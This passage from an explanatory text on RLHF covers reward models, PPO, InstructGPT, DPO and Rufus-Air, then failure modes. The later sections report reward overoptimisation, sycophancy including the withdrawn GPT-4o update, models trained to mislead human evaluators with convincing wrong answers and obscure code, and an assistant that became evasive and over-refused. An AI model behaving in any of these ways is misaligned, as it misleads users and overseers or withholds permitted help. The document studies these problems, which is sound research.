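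Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. People chose the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model over the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Part of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about 5 percentage points, but people still chose the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65% of the time.

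### Collecting the comparisons

The answers usually come from the supervised fine-tuned model, so that labellers judge the kind of text the policy produces. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, which overlapped heavily. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all the prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They had to process all the comparisons from each prompt together instead.

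People often disagree about which answer is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, the same rate Stiennon and colleagues had found among researchers comparing summaries. Labellers can also agree that a poor answer is good. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers rated a model's output highly, but the researchers thought it was fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and the labellers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time.

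### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into a reward, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

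The reward model learns its scores by minimising

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. Suppose that, for the question about the price of 12 pens, the reward model gives the correct answer A a score of 2 and the friendly but wrong answer B a score of 1. It therefore predicts that 73% of labellers will choose A. A labeller who does so produces a loss of 0.31, and the update widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. A labeller who chooses B produces a loss of 1.31, and the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A, these pushes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

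Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same predictions as scores of 2 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

The model also makes assumptions that real preferences can violate. Differences in score have to add up, so if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C. An answer that half the labellers love and half hate gets the same score as one that leaves everybody indifferent. People also sometimes click the wrong button, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of choices were random, which caps any prediction at 95%.

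### Training the reward model

The reward model is a language model, often a copy of the fine-tuned one. Developers replace the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT policies of every size because training a reward model with 175 billion was unstable.

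Ouyang and colleagues tested how far the result depended on particular people by dividing their labellers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the models predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have.

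### The objective and its optimum

The reward model's score now takes the place of the reward in the KL-penalised objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

The reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because a policy that drifts too far can produce text that the reward model scores too highly.

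This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short:

1. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/ref) over the policy's own answers, so the objective is the average of r − β log(π/ref).
2. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into minimising the average of log(π/ref) − r/β.
3. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the quantity inside the average equals the logarithm of π / (ref × exp(r/β)).
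4. The terms ref × exp(r/β) do not sum to 1 over all answers. Call their sum Z(x), and let π* be each term divided by Z(x), which makes π* a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x).
5. Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that brings the KL divergence down to zero, which is π* itself:

π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy could give only three answers to the pen question, and the reward model scored answer C, which just sets another exercise, at −1.

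| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2 | 50% | 58% | 81% | 92% |
| B (friendly, wrong) | 1 | 30% | 29% | 18% | 8% |
| C (another exercise) | −1 | 20% | 13% | 2% | under 1% |

The optimal policy depends on the reference policy's probabilities as well as the reward. In the earlier yes-or-no model, with the same rewards and a β of 0.5, the optimal probability of "yes" is 88% if the reference policy's probability is 50%, but only 7% if it is 1%. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

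A small β makes the optimal policy extreme. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, at which a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. No training run of practical length gets near such a policy, so how far a model moves also depends on when its developers stop training. They cannot compute the optimal policy directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer.

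### Proximal policy optimisation

The basic policy-gradient rule uses each batch of rollouts for one update and then needs new ones, because the policy that produced them no longer exists. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers want to take several steps per batch without moving so far that the rollouts become misleading. For their robots, Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm called TRPO, which solves a constrained optimisation problem at every update. *Simple Policy Optimization*, a later paper on the same family of algorithms, describes this as highly inefficient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a simple cap. For each token, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises

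min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The advantage, A, estimates how much better the result was than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.12. Above that, the objective is flat and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when earlier steps have moved a token's probability the wrong way. For example, if the advantage is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term, 0.5 × A, is smaller than the clipped term,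 0.8 × A. PPO then uses the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the update pushes the probability back up.

The limit ε applies to each batch, while β limits the total distance from the reference policy over the whole run. InstructGPT's training took eight steps on each batch of 512 rollouts and went through about 500 batches. It needed four networks: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and a value function, which estimates the expected reward used to calculate the advantage.

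### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The tasks included spotting sensitive content and ranking answers as the researchers would. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Most prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website, and about 96% were in English.

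| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

On new customers' prompts, labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Customers had written these prompts for models that follow instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

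People preferred the small model because it did as they asked, not because it was more capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 56% and the large GPT-3 scored 79%. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and more when both were told to be offensive. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

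Fine-tuning took far less computing than pretraining. Training the largest model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

PPO also made the model worse at other tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning, adding a third term to the objective:

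E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ ref) + γ × E[log π(pretraining text)]

They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as rollouts. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
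| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text worked less well on DROP when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone 13.1, and PPO with pretraining text 15.2. A model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the decline from GPT-3's score.

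Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully restore the test scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, with GPT-3 itself as the reference. The penalty compares the two policies only on customers' prompts, which cover a much narrower range of material than pretraining text. Few of those prompts asked for translation or reading tests, which is probably why the penalty does little to protect those abilities.

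InstructGPT also learned habits from its labellers' preferences. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions caused this, because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. A model can learn to flatter in the same way if labellers like flattery. The researchers acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a small group of contractors, who followed instructions written by OpenAI and judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons.

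### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or any rollouts. Their method, DPO, uses the formula for the optimal policy backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

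Z(x) is still impossible to calculate, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

L = −average of log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / ref(y_l|x)))

The policy is now its own reward model, and an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Training starts with the two models equal, so every implied preference is 50% and the loss on every pair is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the implied preference reaches 73% when the policy has shifted the odds toward the preferred answer by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If each answer has 100 tokens, this takes an average change of only 5% in each token's probability, up in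 the preferred answer and down in the other.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the change is larger when the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary because the model could degenerate without it.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using models of about 6 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

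The evidence for general dialogue is weaker. The only PPO model Rafailov and colleagues had did no better than a base model with no further training, so as a substitute for PPO they sampled 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better. These results show that DPO can match PPO on small models and short answers, with a much simpler training process.

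DPO's weakness is that it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which come from the reference policy at best and often from another model. As training changes the policy, it may start to produce answers unlike any in the dataset, including bad ones, and DPO's loss does not detect this. In standard RLHF, the reward model scores whatever the policy currently produces, even for prompts that no labeller has seen, like all of InstructGPT's PPO prompts. Its scores can still become unreliable if nobody collects new comparisons, as happened with Pong.

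The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. It is the same whether the policy leaves the preferred answer's probability unchanged and divides the other's by 10, or divides the preferred answer's by 2 and the other's by 20. In the second case, both answers become less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

### The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air

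*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon post-trained an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. RLHF was the last of eight stages, after supervised fine-tuning and six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The earlier stages had made the model's answers longer but not correspondingly more useful, and none had included a check for harmful or incoherent final answers. RLHF was meant to fix both problems. It ran last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and a late start limits how long the policy trains against that reward.

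Chang and colleagues collected no new human labels for this stage. They trained on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. They ignored these marks because a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the policy's new answers. They preferred this method to DPO because it applies the reward to the policy's own answers. They used GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO needs no value function because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

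The team lowered positive scores for overlong answers, with a larger penalty for longer answers, and left negative scores unchanged. It released the version of the model it had after iteration 29.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
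| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The Arena-Hard figures are win rates against an early version of GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. They show that training on one AI system's scores led another to rate the model higher, and the tests involved no human readers. Rufus-Air's creative writing score rose a lot from a low base but stayed below the 60.3% achieved by the original developer's own post-trained version of the same base model. The other scores hardly changed, although InstructGPT's losses had suggested they might fall.

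Chang and colleagues also report that, in earlier attempts, training on the full set of HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. They then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate replies, about a third of the total. HelpSteer3, another public dataset, has more varied and complex tasks, but the reward model couldn't score them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with many detailed constraints and prompts that required tool use were also unsuitable because the reward model couldn't score them reliably.

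Of the three datasets that Chang and colleagues considered, the one that worked best had the shortest replies, averaging under 80 tokens. Even its preferred replies received a negative average score from the reward model. The dataset's advantage was that the reward model could evaluate new answers to its prompts, though the researchers warn that even there a higher score did not always mean a better answer.

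## What goes wrong when a model is trained to win approval

A reward model sometimes mispredicts what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer the worse answer. Both errors matter more once reinforcement learning starts, because training searches for high-scoring answers, which may be good or just overrated by the reward model.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a simple case in which the score equals an answer's true quality plus an independent random error. If quality and error vary equally, half of a score's excess over the average is error, on average. An answer that scores 1 point above average is expected to be 0.5 points better than average, and one that scores 4 points above is expected to be 2 points better.

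Picking answers with higher scores still improves quality in this case, though by less than you would expect from the scores. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then pads its answers well past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup.

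### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring the effect with people would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold one. They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the small model scores highest.

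The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the errors then reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.4, the gain in true quality under PPO would be 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1, peak at 1.8 at a divergence of 20, and fall back to zero at 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

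One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of only 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model scored the tornado sentence 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. Results for single questions are erratic, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers was a passable one about potholes. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

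Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the decline can begin before training completes one pass through the preference data.

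The evidence is mixed on whether larger models over-optimise less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under DPO-type methods. It also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, earning a higher measured reward but a lower true reward.

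### Limits, fresh comparisons and several reward models

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, developers who use the penalty still need to know how far to let the policy move from its starting point.

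*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the stopping point to the amount of preference data. It treats training as picking the best of many random candidates with imperfect information. A policy with a KL divergence of K can pick roughly the best of e^K candidates, and the best of n normally distributed values is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The amount of data imposes a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

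Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak in true quality depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak followed the predicted curve closely. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%. They advise letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times the data would justify raising the limit by about 2.3 nats. In their tests, they selected and reweighted sampled answers, without training a policy or using human raters.

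Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers addresses the cause more directly, as the Pong experiments suggested. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β × d × log k to true quality. In the made-up example, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0 at a divergence of 20. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, and they did not test it.

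Developers can also score answers with several reward models and distrust those on which the models disagree. This catches errors particular to one model, but models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other remedies, including retraining reward models on extra data and merging several into one.

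### Flattery

Experiments with a gold model leave out human raters' errors. The best-studied result of those errors is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

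Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset to see what raters reward. They had GPT-4 label each pair of replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

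The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave a persuasive reply that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. This result partly reflects higher scores for more detailed replies. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the reply that agreed with the user, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging someone else's belief.

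During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of several replies, called best-of-n sampling, reduced some kinds of flattery. Sharma and colleagues got more truthful answers, without retraining the reward model, by adding a user's request for truthfulness to the text it scored. On the hardest misconceptions, they also tested picking the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to flatter. About 75% of the replies picked with Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

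### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes makes flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each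 change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The trial could not reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. It promised to add such a test, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgment.

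### How much of the flattery comes from preferences

Two studies from late 2026 question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. Its three tests checked how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral), and whether it gives indulgent advice, such as by accepting a false premise.

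| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Gives indulgent advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
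| | Olmo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so the small models may have copied their flattery. All three models were also trained with DPO or a similar method on fixed pairs of answers, so the study did not test long optimisation against a reward model. In all three families, the preferred answers contained more of the internal pattern associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also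 reports two confounds in SycEval, the benchmark used in the first test.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim called for correction or doubt. The researchers first checked three sets of human comparisons for a general preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference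 for agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked.

AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an AI judge's scores, using grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers when the instructions emphasised a value, compared with 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some increased inappropriate agreement and emphasising others reduced it.

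The same study tested 14 finished models, the newest of which were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so current training methods can nearly eliminate this behaviour on this kind of test. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

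Users can also reduce sycophancy through the prompt. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. When the models were asked to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence.

### Wrong answers that convince people

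Flattery is fairly easy to recognise, but a policy can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. They trained the first with PPO against either a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes or one built from people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they imitated how their evaluators checked code by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

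They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing students ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose. The last column below counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
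| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's more readable attempt passed 58% but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

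The models were small, and the time limits made the evaluators' job harder. But giving raters more time may not be enough, because the specialised reward model learned from people who had judged without a time limit, and it produced the largest increase in evaluators' errors. Training on true correctness improved the models and misled evaluators far less often, but it requires a known answer or a full set of tests, which many tasks lack.

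Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than guessing on the models trained by RLHF. Wen and colleagues suggest giving evaluators AI assistance, such as critiques or generated tests, but note that few studies have tried such help on subtle, misleading errors.

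### Lost calibration

When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, for example, it is right 70% of the time. Next-token training encourages calibration by pushing a model to match actual frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Its theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but doesn't rule that out.

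The formula for the optimal policy shows how a model can lose calibration. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% and one alternative the remaining 30%, and the favourite is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the favourite 1 point higher and β is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the favourite's odds by e². This raises its probability to 95%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

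*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises research as finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The best-known evidence for this is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2's base and chat versions and also found the base model well calibrated. More recent work shows that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

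RLHF is probably not the only cause of overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which would teach the language model to sound sure. But it also cites a study that attributes overconfidence mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data. Similarly, Yang and colleagues trace flattery to the fine-tuning stage.

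The common remedy is temperature scaling, which sets the finished model's temperature so that its confidence matches its accuracy on test questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that this often works better than techniques applied during training. But it can't undo every distortion. In the example above, a temperature of 3.4 brings 95% back down to 70%. The same training would have raised an accurate 90% to 98.5%, and the same temperature would lower that to 78%.

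Developers can also train models to be better calibrated. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, without human labels. This improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

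## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

In RLAIF, a language model judges answers in place of the people used in RLHF. It reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, or it scores a single answer. The rest of the process can stay the same. AI judges are fast and cheap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that its AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Developers can also change what they are training for by rewriting the judge's instructions, without hiring people to relabel the data.

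Liu, Shi and Sun describe the switch to AI feedback as replacing the probability that people prefer one answer to another with the probability that a model does. The result therefore depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how training affects any difference between them. Random errors do limited harm, because they shrink the gap between two answers' rewards without changing which is higher, but a consistent bias does more. Suppose people split evenly between a short answer and a long one, but the AI judge picks the long one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. A policy that started at even odds would then give the long answer 98% of the time.

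### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had earlier used human labels to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but it became evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give stock refusals for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted training goals that people could read. Nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, so they wrote a "constitution" of short principles, 16 for revising answers and 16 for comparing them. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and said that a wider group of people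 should redevelop them.

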